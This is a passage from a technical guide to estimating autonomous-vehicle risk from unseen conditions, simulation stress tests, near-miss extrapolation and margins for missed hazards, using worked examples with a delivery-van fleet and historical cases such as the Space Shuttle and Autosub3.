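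More importantly, completeness in this sense limits the frequency of each missing category but not their combined frequency. Suppose 100,000 categories each occur once in 10 million samples. None is common enough to contradict the claim in the worked example, but together they make up 1% of all samples. In 50,000 samples, about 500 would appear once each, and the Good–Turing estimate would be 500 / 50,000, or 1%. Engineers who want to know the total risk should report the number of categories seen exactly once, and use the coupon-collector result to plan how long to drive to encounter a category of a given frequency.

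### Counting conditions with too few observations

A condition the vans have met twice is hardly better tested than one they have never met. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the missing mass to include rarely met conditions. The blind-spot mass is the total probability of all states (combinations of conditions) that appear fewer than τ times in the data. When τ = 1, it equals the missing mass.

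They also show how a good average can hide poor performance in these states:

overall accuracy = (1 − blind-spot mass) × accuracy in well-sampled states + blind-spot mass × accuracy in the rest

For instance, a system with a blind-spot mass of 10% could be right 99% of the time in well-sampled states and 59% of the time elsewhere, and still score 95% overall.

The experiments used wearable motion sensors and hospital records, not vehicles. One public data set contained 1,533 five-second windows from two people doing 14 activities. The researchers divided the activities by sensor tilt into 44 states, then by intensity of movement into 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, although the data stayed the same. When the researchers used still finer states on a separate data set of their own, it reached 94.9% at τ = 5. It was also 94.9% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

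Pal and colleagues take this agreement as evidence of a general property of machine-learning systems. The evidence is weak because they chose how finely to divide the states in both cases, and the hospital figure means only that about 14 of the 275 patients had a diagnosis that appeared five times or more. Almost any small sample sorted by detailed codes would give a similar result.

The calculation also departs from the method in the paper's subtitle. Pal and colleagues computed their results from observed frequencies, which assign a probability of zero to every unseen state. A Good–Turing version would avoid this. Lee and Böhme give the estimate for the categories seen exactly k times as (k + 1) × f₍k+1₎ / n, where f₍k+1₎ is the number of categories seen k + 1 times. Suppose the vans' records contain 60 categories seen once, 25 seen twice, 15 three times, 10 four times and 8 five times.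 The probability of a category with fewer than five sightings is then:

(60 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 15 + 4 × 10 + 5 × 8) / 300,000 = 0.00078

This amounts to 7,800 encounters a year, including the 2,000 with unseen categories. Observed frequencies would give 6,500 because they leave out the unseen categories.

The engineers need to justify their choice of τ. After five encounters without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. To show that the vans fail in fewer than one in 100 encounters with a given category, the engineers would need about 300 encounters without a failure. For a category that occurs once in 300,000 miles, that would take the whole fleet nine years.

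### Why fixing surprises may not help

When developers fix each problem they find, how quickly surprises become rarer depends on how many types of surprise there are. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two cases that both start with one unsafe surprise per million miles. In the first, there are 100 types, and a billion miles of testing reveal each about ten times. In the second, there are 100,000 types, and the same testing reveals about 1% of them. Fixing all of those improves the rate only to one surprise per 1.01 million miles.

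The contrast is even clearer with 10 types and a more realistic test. Suppose two fleets each drive 30 million miles, the failure-free distance that the example fleet needs, and then fix every type of surprise they have met:

| | Fleet with 10 types | Fleet with 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one type | 10 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | About 30 | About 30 |
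| Different types met | 9 or 10 | About 30 |
| Types met exactly once | 1 or 2 | About 30 |
| Miles between surprises after all fixes | About 20 million | 1.0003 million |

Both fleets report about 30 surprises, and the second has fixed three times as many types, but its passengers are not noticeably safer. At 10 million miles a year, the second fleet would take about 6,900 years to encounter half of its types.

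The Good–Turing estimate can distinguish the two fleets even if nobody knows how many types of surprise exist. For the first fleet, one or two singles in 30 million miles imply one new surprise per 15 to 30 million miles. For the second, 30 singles imply one per million miles. A developer can test Koopman's argument on its own data by plotting the number of singles against miles driven. The number eventually falls if there are few types. If it keeps rising in proportion to the miles, fixing individual surprises achieves little.

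Koopman had introduced the argument earlier that year in a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). A distribution has a heavy tail when its rare outcomes are together too likely to ignore. The post presents the heavy tail of surprises as a possibility, and a slide in the workshop talk has a question mark after the phrase. The arithmetic is sound, but it does not establish that real roads resemble the second fleet, and companies rarely publish the counts needed to check this.

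A fix may cover more than the surprise that prompted it. Teaching the vans to track a pickup being towed at an angle might also help with swinging trailers and sliding cars. Koopman accepts in the post that engineers can generalise this way. If each of the 30 fixes covered a random 1,000 of the 100,000 types, the rate of surprises would fall by about a quarter. If each covered 100, it would fall by only 3%. A fix can also fail on the case it targets. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a Texas school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

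### Repeated sightings and a changing world

All of these calculations treat observations as independent draws from a world that stays the same. Driving records often contain several views of one event, and counting each view separately makes the estimated missing mass too low. If the two collisions in Phoenix were treated as two sightings, off-angle towing would no longer count as a condition seen only once, and the estimate would fall even though both collisions were part of the same event.

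The error can be very large. Pananjady and colleagues consider a sequence that usually repeats its last observation, drawn from far more categories than there are observations. If it does so 99% of the time, the Good–Turing estimate averages at most 1%, while the true missing mass is more than 75%. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily correct this. They instead compare each observation only with those outside a window of time around it, so that repeats close together in time don't count as second sightings. This did much better than the ordinary estimate in simulations and on text.

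Many vans can meet the same unusual condition at once, so a window around each van's own recordings is not enough. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, give examples such as wildfires, clock changes and Halloween costumes. The engineers should count such an episode once, however many vans recorded it. In the example fleet, 25 categories have two sightings each. If the two sightings in each of 15 of these categories came from a single event, the number of singles would rise from 60 to 75 and the estimate from 2,000 to 2,500 encounters a year.

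Changes in the world usually push the error in the same direction. The whole fleet drives 300,000 miles in 11 days, so the engineers could base an estimate for a full year on part of one June, with no Halloween costumes, fallen leaves or low winter sun. Hauer and colleagues similarly argue that more data from flat country will hardly reveal what happens in the mountains. A simple improvement is to take a random 3% of the segments from a full year, which gives the same 300,000 miles with every season in them. When the vans move into a new district, the engineers should start a separate count there. No sample can include conditions that do not exist yet, such as a new kind of scooter, so the estimate also needs an expiry date.

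### Disputed categories and unequal harm

The estimate also depends on how the driving is divided into categories. If every segment were its own category, all 300,000 would be singles and the estimated missing mass would be 100%, while if "driving" were the only category, it would be zero. Between these extremes, a coarser list generally lowers the estimate, as it did for the wearable sensors. Wrong labels can also raise the estimate, because one false detection of a rare category creates a single. To find these errors, an engineer can check 60 singles by hand in a day.

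Software that must choose from a fixed list causes the opposite error. It cannot report a new category, so the estimate covers only the listed ones. In the motorway driving studied by de Gelder and colleagues, a quarter fitted none of the ten categories they used, and that quarter could contain many singles that nobody has named. Reviewing a random sample of segments, as in an assessment of coverage, reduces this problem.

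No single level of detail is correct, but some are easier to defend. Two conditions can share a category if the vans should respond to them in the same way and could fail for the same reason. This rule would separate a pickup towed straight from one towed at an angle, but would group pickups of different colors. Setting the rule before the count prevents anyone from merging categories later to improve the result. Calculating the estimate with both a coarse and a fine list shows how much it depends on the level of detail.

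The least certain number in the calculation is the rate of one serious injury per 1,000 encounters. Engineers might take it from common conditions, but rare conditions are probably more dangerous because the vans have had less training and testing in them, so the estimate of harm would probably be too low. Koopman compares the problem to studying a million lottery tickets, which would probably include no jackpot even though the jackpot matters most. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each state by the harm it could cause. In their example, a fall has five times the weight of walking. This helps with rare states in the data, but engineers cannot weight a state that nobody has identified.

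Each single was new compared with the rest of the records, so the share of singles in which the vans behaved dangerously estimates the share for unseen categories. If the vans braked too late in six of the 60, the engineers should expect about 200 such failures in the year's 2,000 encounters. Sixty singles are far too few to estimate the risk of serious injury. Even if none of them led to a serious injury, the zero-failure formula only limits the proportion to about one in 20, which would allow 100 serious-injury crashes a year. Confirming a limit of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 singles without a serious injury, 50 times as many as the vans have recorded.

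## Search for hazards with simulation and stress tests

The example vans would need decades to encounter many of the conditions missing from their records. A simulator can produce these conditions immediately, without endangering anyone. Engineers use simulators to find new failures and to estimate how often failures occur, but a method that works well for one purpose can give wrong answers for the other.

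In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish three tasks. Falsification looks for any sequence of events that makes the system break a safety rule. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable of those sequences. Failure probability estimation calculates how often the system would fail in ordinary operation.

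A program that steers simulated traffic at the vans might cause a crash in 200 of 1,000 drives. The vans would not crash on 20% of real drives, because real drivers are not trying to hit them. Many of the 200 crashes may also be repeats of the same failure. This kind of search, called falsification, tends to converge on a single failure and leave the others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

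Estimating the probability of failure is more informative than searching only for individual failures or the most likely failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that the same results also contain both. But the estimate requires a model of how often each disturbance occurs on the road.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

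A crash is nearly always possible in a simulator, since an oncoming car can swerve into the van's lane too late for any response. *Adaptive stress testing* avoids filling the results with such cases by searching for the likeliest path to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. At each time step it chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next movement. The reward has three parts:

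- a bonus if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty if it does not, equal to the distance by which the system avoided one
- the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, added at every step

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program earns a higher reward for likelier sequences. A crash that needs three independent one-in-100 disturbances has a probability of one in a million. One that needs a single one-in-10,000 disturbance is 100 times likelier.

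The team tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. In 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the search brought the aircraft within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. This rate does not estimate how often aircraft come that close in real traffic, because the team chose starting positions likely to lead to a close approach and the program then picked the pilots' manoeuvres.

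With three aircraft, the search found 25 such events in 100 encounters. In some, the system assigned all three the same climb rate, so they approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this hazard, but finding it again showed that the search could detect a real design problem.

Adaptive stress testing relies on accurate probabilities for the disturbances. Some of the near-collisions required a pilot to accelerate suddenly towards the other aircraft. Lee and colleagues judged these cases even rarer than their model predicted, because the simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.

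A search that finds no failures does not establish that the system is safe, because it may have missed some. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that a search program rewarded for choosing likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never reach a failure. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, they found failures with an algorithm that explores more widely, while other reinforcement learning methods found none.

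### Importance sampling

Engineers can use *importance sampling* to estimate real-world frequencies from a deliberately dangerous test. They make dangerous events more common than in the real world, then reduce the weight of each result by the same factor.

In this invented example, one cut-in in 10,000 leaves the van a dangerously short gap. The engineers simulate 100,000 cut-ins and make short gaps 1,000 times too common:

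| | Short gap | Ordinary gap |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the road | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Share in the test | 10% | 90% |
| Simulated cut-ins | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Crashes | 200 | 0 |
| Weight of each crash | 1/1,000 | 1.11 |

The unweighted result is one crash per 500 cut-ins. With the weights, the 200 crashes count as 0.2, so the estimate is 0.2 crashes per 100,000 cut-ins, or two per million. Without oversampling, the engineers would have to simulate 100 million cut-ins to see 200 crashes. At the earlier rate of 180 cut-ins per 100 hours, the fleet meets 720,000 a year, which implies about 1.4 crashes of any severity a year.

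In general, if P(x) is the probability of scenario x on the road and q(x) its probability in the test, then:

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) × sum over the crashes in n tests of P(x) / q(x)

The engineers must know P(x), which describes how often each scenario x occurs in real operation. If short gaps are twice as common as the engineers assumed, the crash rate from short gaps is also twice as high as they estimated. The test must also give every scenario that could cause a crash some chance of appearing. If the simulator cannot produce a towed pickup, for example, the estimate leaves out crashes involving one.

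The estimate also depends, less obviously, on the ordinary gaps. A single crash among them would carry a weight of 1.11 and raise the estimate from two per million to 13 per million. After 90,000 ordinary cut-ins without a crash, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 33 per million at 95% confidence. The engineers can therefore defend "two per million" only if they have other evidence that ordinary gaps almost never lead to crashes.

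Testers may also not know which events to oversample. *Multilevel splitting*, which Corso and colleagues describe, finds them in stages. The program simulates 1,000 drives, keeps the 100 that came closest to a crash, creates 1,000 variations of those, and repeats. If a tenth of the drives in the sixth stage end in a crash, the estimated probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million, from 6,000 drives. Testers can also look for dangerous events with an older, less safe version of the software, which fails more often but in related ways.

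### Training the traffic to be dangerous

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a neural network that learns what to oversample. It controls the simulated vehicle that poses the greatest danger to the car under test. At each moment, it sets the probability that this vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The other simulated vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic.

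Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a simpler version of this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from. The researchers removed those moments and joined the dangerous ones, which is why they call the method "dense". After they discarded 99.3% of the time steps in the simpler task, the network learned to cause crashes.

The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%:

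| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

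The track tests used a real Lincoln car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove on closed tracks with only virtual traffic around it, so a simulated collision hurt nobody.

On the two-lane highway, trained traffic caused a crash in 3.21 of every 1,000 tests, about 20,000 times as often as natural traffic. After weighting, the crash rates agreed with those from 234 million simulated tests in natural traffic. This check is unusually thorough, but at the measured rate those tests contained only about 37 crashes, enough to reveal a large bias but not one of 10%.

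A method that finds many crashes can still misestimate how often they happen. In one failed variant, the network learned from the same traffic it was making increasingly hostile. The crash rate rose throughout training, yet the finished test underestimated how often the car would crash in natural traffic.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because on average they match estimates from simulated natural traffic. This does not show that the simulated traffic matches real traffic. The researchers also varied only moving vehicles and road layout, so their results provide no evidence about snow, roadworks or ice falling from a truck.

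### The curse of rarity

Two of the researchers gave the underlying problem a name. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, define the *curse of rarity* as the difficulty of learning from data in which the important events are extremely rare and the number of variables is very large. They measure rarity as:

r = −log₁₀(probability of a safety-critical event)

If one sample in 10^r is critical, training a network on all the data instead of only the critical events makes the variance of the random error in each training step at least 10^r times as large, under simplifying assumptions. When one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. The problem gets worse as a car gets safer, because it then has fewer failures to learn from.

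Image recognition has a similar difficulty. Common objects can outnumber rare, safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, but the usual corrections for unbalanced data handle ratios of only about 1,000 to one.

Liu and Feng argue that only the rarity of dangerous events matters, not whether they form a long tail. Their argument is convincing for training a network or estimating a total crash rate, but not for deciding what to do about the failures. In the earlier comparison of two fleets with equally frequent surprises, fixes helped the fleet with 10 types of surprise far more than the one with 100,000.

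Liu's group has since moved from testing cars to training them. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) reports that training on near misses together with crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity, the university's test track. Near misses are about 1,000 times as common as crashes in simulated testing, and they provide examples of how to avoid a crash. Liu also describes a "seesaw problem", in which a car is trained to handle one failure and then another form of it or an entirely new one appears. Developers therefore have to repeat all the tests after each fix, not just the one the car failed.

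### From near misses to crashes

*Extreme value theory* estimates the frequency of events more extreme than any in the data. Hydrologists use it for floods, and traffic researchers use it to extrapolate from near misses to crashes. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) measures each near miss by its time to collision, which is how soon two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, and treats a time of zero as a crash.

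The analyst keeps only the near misses below a threshold of u seconds and fits a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution to them. The fitted curve gives:

P(crash, given a near miss) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how widely the near misses are spread, and ξ describes how quickly the curve falls towards zero. Small changes in ξ have large effects. If the example vans have 10,000 near misses a year below two seconds and σ is 0.4 seconds, the predictions are:

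| ξ | Predicted crashes a year |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 9.8 |
| −0.15 | 1.0 |
| −0.20 | 0 |

A sample of 100 near misses is too small to tell these three values apart.

The method has the advantage of not assuming a fixed ratio of near misses to crashes. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) explains that it does assume the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. As with the near-miss estimates described earlier, this assumption is doubtful for crashes in which the van never detects the obstacle.

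Liu and colleagues tested the method on human-driven traffic at five junctions in Leeds, England. They simulated an hour of traffic at each junction five times with conventional rule-based drivers, and again with a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They compared the predictions with police records from 2021 to 2023. Crash rates predicted from the neural network's near misses were in line with the records, while near misses from the rule-based drivers gave no meaningful prediction. The crashes in the neural network's simulations were a poor guide to real crash rates.

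This is probably because the network's training data contained many near misses but hardly any crashes. Five junctions are a small sample, but the result suggests that engineers should extrapolate from simulated near misses instead of counting simulated crashes. They can also use near misses that driverless cars record in real traffic. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews how Anis and colleagues used sensor data from such cars to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

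### Scenes that nobody recorded

By 2026, developers could also generate entire scenes with AI. A *world model* is a neural network that predicts how a scene will look and change, so it can turn a written request into a simulated drive. In February 2026, Waymo announced one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. The Waymo model produces camera and lidar data, and Waymo's examples included simulated encounters with a tornado and with an elephant. Because Genie 3 learned from a broad range of video, it can depict things Waymo's cars have never recorded.

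Simulating an elephant can show how the vans would react to one, but not how often they would meet one, because how often elephants appear in the output depends on the requests and the training videos. People film elephants far more often than they encounter them while driving. A tornado's simulated lidar signal is also difficult to check if no car has recorded a real one. The simulated scene may not match the request, as Cui and colleagues found when they measured coverage in generative simulators.

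Engineers can use other data to estimate how often a hazard occurs. If a world model produces a pickup being towed at an angle, they can add the condition to their list and search 300,000 miles of recordings for it. Six independent sightings would imply about 200 encounters a year. If they found none, they could be 95% confident that there are at most about 100 a year. Information from tow-truck operators and police records may narrow that range.

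Collections of rare real scenes have the same limitation. In 2025 Waymo released about 4,000 clips, 12 hours in total, of situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. Recording that many hours of them by chance would take at least 40,000 hours on the road, so the clips are a quick way to look for failures. But if the vans failed in 5% of the clips, engineers could not convert that into a crash rate without knowing how often each kind of situation occurs on the road.

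### Whether generated scenarios meet ISO 21448's needs

Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on scenario generation, all published before 2023, against two requirements they drew from ISO 21448. The scenarios should cover the whole ODD and foreseeable misuse, and they should help to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios. No technique met both:

| Technique | Strength | Weakness |
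|---|---|---|
| Derive scenarios from recorded traffic | Realistic | Limited by what the recordings contain |
| Optimise scenarios for danger | Finds hazardous behaviour | Can settle on one kind of danger and miss the rest |
| Combine listed elements systematically | Explores widely | Does not aim for hazards, and may be unrealistic |
| Have experts write scenarios | Can include any element an expert thinks of | Too slow for large numbers |

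None of the automated approaches included every element that a real operational design domain would probably need. The reviewers cite gravel, snow, motorbikes, yellow lane markings and a broken bulb in a traffic light as examples of missing elements. They recommend combining the techniques and call for a way to judge a set of scenarios independently of the method that produced it.

The review predates world models, which can add snow or gravel to a scene on request. Someone still has to request the change, or let the model vary the scene and then recognise what is new. The review counted a scenario as unknown if it did not come from recordings, databases or experts, so a developer should check generated scenarios against its own list of known hazards before reporting how many unknown hazards it has found.

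### Checking the simulator against the road

A simulator contains only the physics and behaviour that someone programmed or that were in its data. Running it longer reduces chance variation but does not correct errors or gaps in what it contains, so the result can be very precise and still wrong. If developers also train the vans' driving software in the same simulator, the software can adapt to the simulator's errors and appear safer there than it is on the road.

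Engineers can measure part of the simulator's error by recording its prediction before collecting new road data. For instance, the simulator might predict 60 cut-ins with a time to collision below one second in 300,000 miles, while the vans encounter 90. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so the simulator probably produces about a third too few of these events. Separate checks can help locate the cause. Replaying a recorded drive tests whether the simulated camera misses the same pedestrians as the real one, and track tests show whether the simulated brakes stop the van in the same distance as the real ones.

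Multiplying the crash estimate by 1.5 would not fully correct it, because the error may be larger for crashes than for near misses. Errors in separate parts of the simulation also multiply together. If short gaps are 1.5 times as common as in the simulation, and crashes after them are twice as likely, the estimate of 1.4 crashes a year in the cut-in example rises to 4.3.

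## Add a margin for risks the analysis missed

A simulation, like a sum over listed chains of events, covers only the causes that somebody put into it. Project managers hold back a reserve for costs that nobody has identified yet, and they need it. After inflation, the costs of Apollo, the Space Shuttle and the Hubble and Webb telescopes grew to between 3 and 4.6 times the early estimates. Benjamin and colleagues propose a similar reserve for accident risk. They point out that space programmes routinely carry margins for cost, schedule and mass. Safety policies for spacecraft, reactors and nuclear weapons encouraged analysts to calculate accident probabilities but required no margin on the result.

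To size a margin for risk, they use older systems whose hidden dangers have since come to light. With hindsight, they estimate the total risk when the system was new, then divide it by the risk that a careful analyst would have calculated at the time. The margin ratio, which covers only the missed part, is one less than the result:

margin ratio = (total risk / known risk) − 1

limit for known causes = target / (1 + margin ratio)

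The target is the acceptance criterion that applies when the system enters service. The margin can shrink as operation reveals the missed risks and engineers correct them.

### Recalculating the Shuttle's risk

The hindsight estimate for the Shuttle comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a 2011 analysis led by T. Hamlin, which applied the programme's final risk model to the design as it stood at each earlier launch. The model included what NASA had learned from the loss of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. It gave a one in 12 risk of losing the crew on the first flight.

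Benjamin and colleagues then corrected for hindsight by replacing the probabilities of the two causes behind those accidents, solid rocket motor failure and debris strikes during ascent, with the lower values that analysts assigned late in the programme. With these values, the total risk just before flight 25, Challenger's last, was about five times what a detailed analysis would have given at the time. Before flight 87, it was about three times what such an analysis would have given.

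The factor of five describes what a thorough analysis would have missed, but some real estimates from the time were much further off. In 1982 a contractor relying on engineering judgement put the risk of losing the crew between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, which is 80 to 800 times lower than the hindsight figure for the first flight. A year later, another contractor used more failure data and estimated one in 35. A margin ratio of 4 would have been enough to correct the second estimate but not the first.

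The comparison also counts only the missed risks that eventually destroyed a Shuttle. Neither total includes serious risks that by luck never destroyed one and that nobody recognised later, so the true ratio may have been higher.

The risk also fell unevenly. It dropped by about 40% after the redesign that followed Challenger, then rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external tank, because more debris began to hit the orbiter. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%. A second paper with the same main title, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), concludes that the risk moved in steps and that trading safety margin for performance could raise it.

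### Launchers and reactors

Most of the other evidence comes from rockets. Across 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998, 28% of the first five launches failed to reach orbit, compared with 7% of all launches up to 1999. Benjamin and colleagues looked more closely at three of these systems. At the start, total risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya/Soyuz family, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure. It was about three times the known risk for the American Atlas, a new design built in a hurry. For Delta, the two were about equal because its designers had started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

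These ratios are rougher than the Shuttle's. Nobody had done a full risk analysis of the early rockets, so the researchers had to infer the known share from the failure record. They based each initial failure rate on the number of launches it took to reach ten failures (19 for Atlas). Other researchers applied different methods to the same data and got significantly different initial rates, some higher and some lower.

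For all three launchers and the Shuttle, the total probability of loss halved in about 40 flights. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the similar pace to a shared policy of removing each cause of failure as soon as it appeared. The policy works only after something has gone wrong, and Atlas lost ten rockets in 19 launches while its engineers were learning.

Core melts at nuclear power reactors have been between 4 and 10 times as frequent as predicted, depending on the period counted. In 1975 the US *Reactor Safety Study* predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 5,000 years, or 4 times the predicted rate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000,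 or 10 times the prediction.

Three accidents are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If they occur independently, the ratio of 4 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 12, so chance alone could nearly explain it. The ratio of 10 is inflated because the count ends shortly after the second accident. The study also predicted the risk of American reactors, while Chernobyl was a Soviet design. The accidents' causes are better evidence than their rate that the study missed risks. Its 1975 calculation covered neither the poor control-room instruments that contributed to Three Mile Island nor the operators' actions that contributed to Chernobyl.

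### The conditions that select a ratio

The guidelines that Benjamin and colleagues derive from these cases run from 0 to 9. The last column applies each ratio to the example fleet, whose target is one serious-injury crash per 10 million miles:

| Margin ratio | Conditions | Basis | Fleet's limit for known causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 operating cycles of the same or an equivalent system, with risk levelled off | Shuttle and three launchers after 125 flights | One per 10 million miles |
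| About 1 | Mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management; no significantly new technology or tight coupling | Delta, first 75 flights | One per 20 million |
| About 2 | Moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; hierarchical management; new technology or tight coupling | Atlas, first 75 flights | One per 30 million |
| About 2 | Significant time pressure and new technology or tight coupling, but safety first and inclusive management | Shuttle, had the improvements made after Columbia been in place | One per 30 million |
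| About 4 | Significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; hierarchical management; new technology or tight coupling | Shuttle, first 75 flights | One per 50 million |
| Up to 9 | Extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical management; technology well beyond existing knowledge | Molniya/Soyuz, first 75 flights | One per 100 million |

"Tight coupling" means the parts of a system depend on each other so closely that a problem in one quickly spreads to others. "New technology" here includes combining existing parts in a new way and scaling a design beyond what its engineers understand.

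The table is based partly on judgement, not only on data. Delta's own record implies a ratio of 0, but the guidelines give it about 1, which errs on the safe side. The second row for a ratio of 2 describes a hypothetical Shuttle. It differs from the row for 4 only in priorities and management, so those two factors alone double the margin.

Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026) gives a threshold of about one in 30 for losing the crew on each of the first two Artemis moon landings, from launch to splashdown. If the risk from unknown causes were four times the risk from known causes, the known risk could be no more than about one in 150 to meet that threshold.

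### The vans' known causes get a fifth of the target

The vans use new technology, and their perception, prediction and braking software are tightly coupled. If the developer is racing a competitor and gives the launch date as much weight as safety, the ratio of missed risk to known risk is 4. Known causes can therefore account for only a fifth of the target, or one serious-injury crash per 50 million miles. The listed chains add up to 0.6 crashes per 10 million miles, three times that limit. With the missed risk added, the estimate becomes 0.6 × 5 = 3 crashes a year, against a target of one.

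The fleet's records provide a check. The Good–Turing estimate, combined with an assumed one serious injury per 1,000 encounters, gave two crashes a year from categories the vans had never met. Dividing 2 by 0.6 gives a ratio of 3.3. The two methods can give different results because the unseen categories include some that are already listed and exclude hazards that the vans have met but the engineers have underrated.

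The margin applies to a calculated risk. A road test that counts actual serious injuries already captures crashes from every cause, so the validation target stays at 30 million failure-free miles.

When the allowance for missed risk is the known total multiplied by a ratio, anything that lowers the known total also lowers the allowance, even if the missed risks are unchanged. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by arguing that protective measures often work against more than one hazard. For example, after the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for foam damage, and the same pictures could reveal damage from micrometeoroids. The researchers accept that their argument fails for fixes that address only one hazard.

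For the vans, suppose narrow fixes to a few listed chains cut the known risk from 0.6 to 0.2. The formula then gives a total of 1.0, exactly the target. But if the missed risk was 2.4 and the fixes didn't reduce it, the true total is 2.6. Driving more slowly would be a better way to reduce the risk, since it makes most collisions less severe, including those nobody has thought of.

A careless analyst would benefit in the same way. If the engineers had found only half of the known risk, the estimate with the margin would be 1.5 crashes a year instead of 3. The guidelines therefore apply only to a full analysis whose known risk is consistent with the long operating records of similar systems.

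### Expert judgement under Antarctic ice

A developer without comparable earlier programmes can instead ask experts about its own vehicle's faults. The National Oceanography Centre in Southampton, England, did this before sending Autosub3, a 6.7-metre robot submarine, under the floating ice of Pine Island Glacier in January 2009. The centre had lost the submarine's predecessor under another Antarctic ice shelf in 2005.

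In *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) gave eight outside experts a list of 63 faults and incidents from Autosub3's history. The experts estimated the probability that each one would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under an ice shelf. All 63 had occurred in open water, so the experts had to estimate how ice would change the probability of loss.

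They disagreed widely. Brito and Griffiths (2009), in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, list each expert's average over the 63 faults:

| Environment | Lowest expert average | Highest expert average | Highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.2% | 7.2% | 34 |
| Coastal water | 0.3% | 9.8% | 31 |
| Sea ice | 1.7% | 28% | 17 |
| Ice shelf | 7.1% | 39% | 6 |

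The team built an optimistic and a pessimistic model for each environment instead of averaging everyone's estimates. The optimists did not always give the lower estimate of risk. In one fault, a loose line had wrapped around the propulsion motor and jammed it. The optimists gave this a 98% chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf, and the pessimists gave it 83%.

The team then turned the judgements into a curve of survival against distance by adapting the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to track patients' survival. The usual curve drops at each death, while theirs drops at each fault, in proportion to the chance that the fault would have caused a loss. If 20 missions were still running at 10 km and one then had a fault with a 40% chance of causing a loss, estimated survival would fall by 2%. In the optimistic ice-shelf model, survival fell by about 10 percentage points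 in the first 30 km and by only two in the next 70 km.

The centre's director had set an acceptable probability of loss for each plan. For the plan the scientists wanted if there was no sea ice, the limit was 20%, but the two models gave 53% and 86%. The engineers redesigned an actuator that had failed on one mission and excluded that mission's faults from the calculation. Based on the shape of the curve, they also decided to monitor the vehicle over its first 43 km before committing it to the ice. Assuming the vehicle also completed ten short missions without a fault, these steps brought the estimate within the limit.

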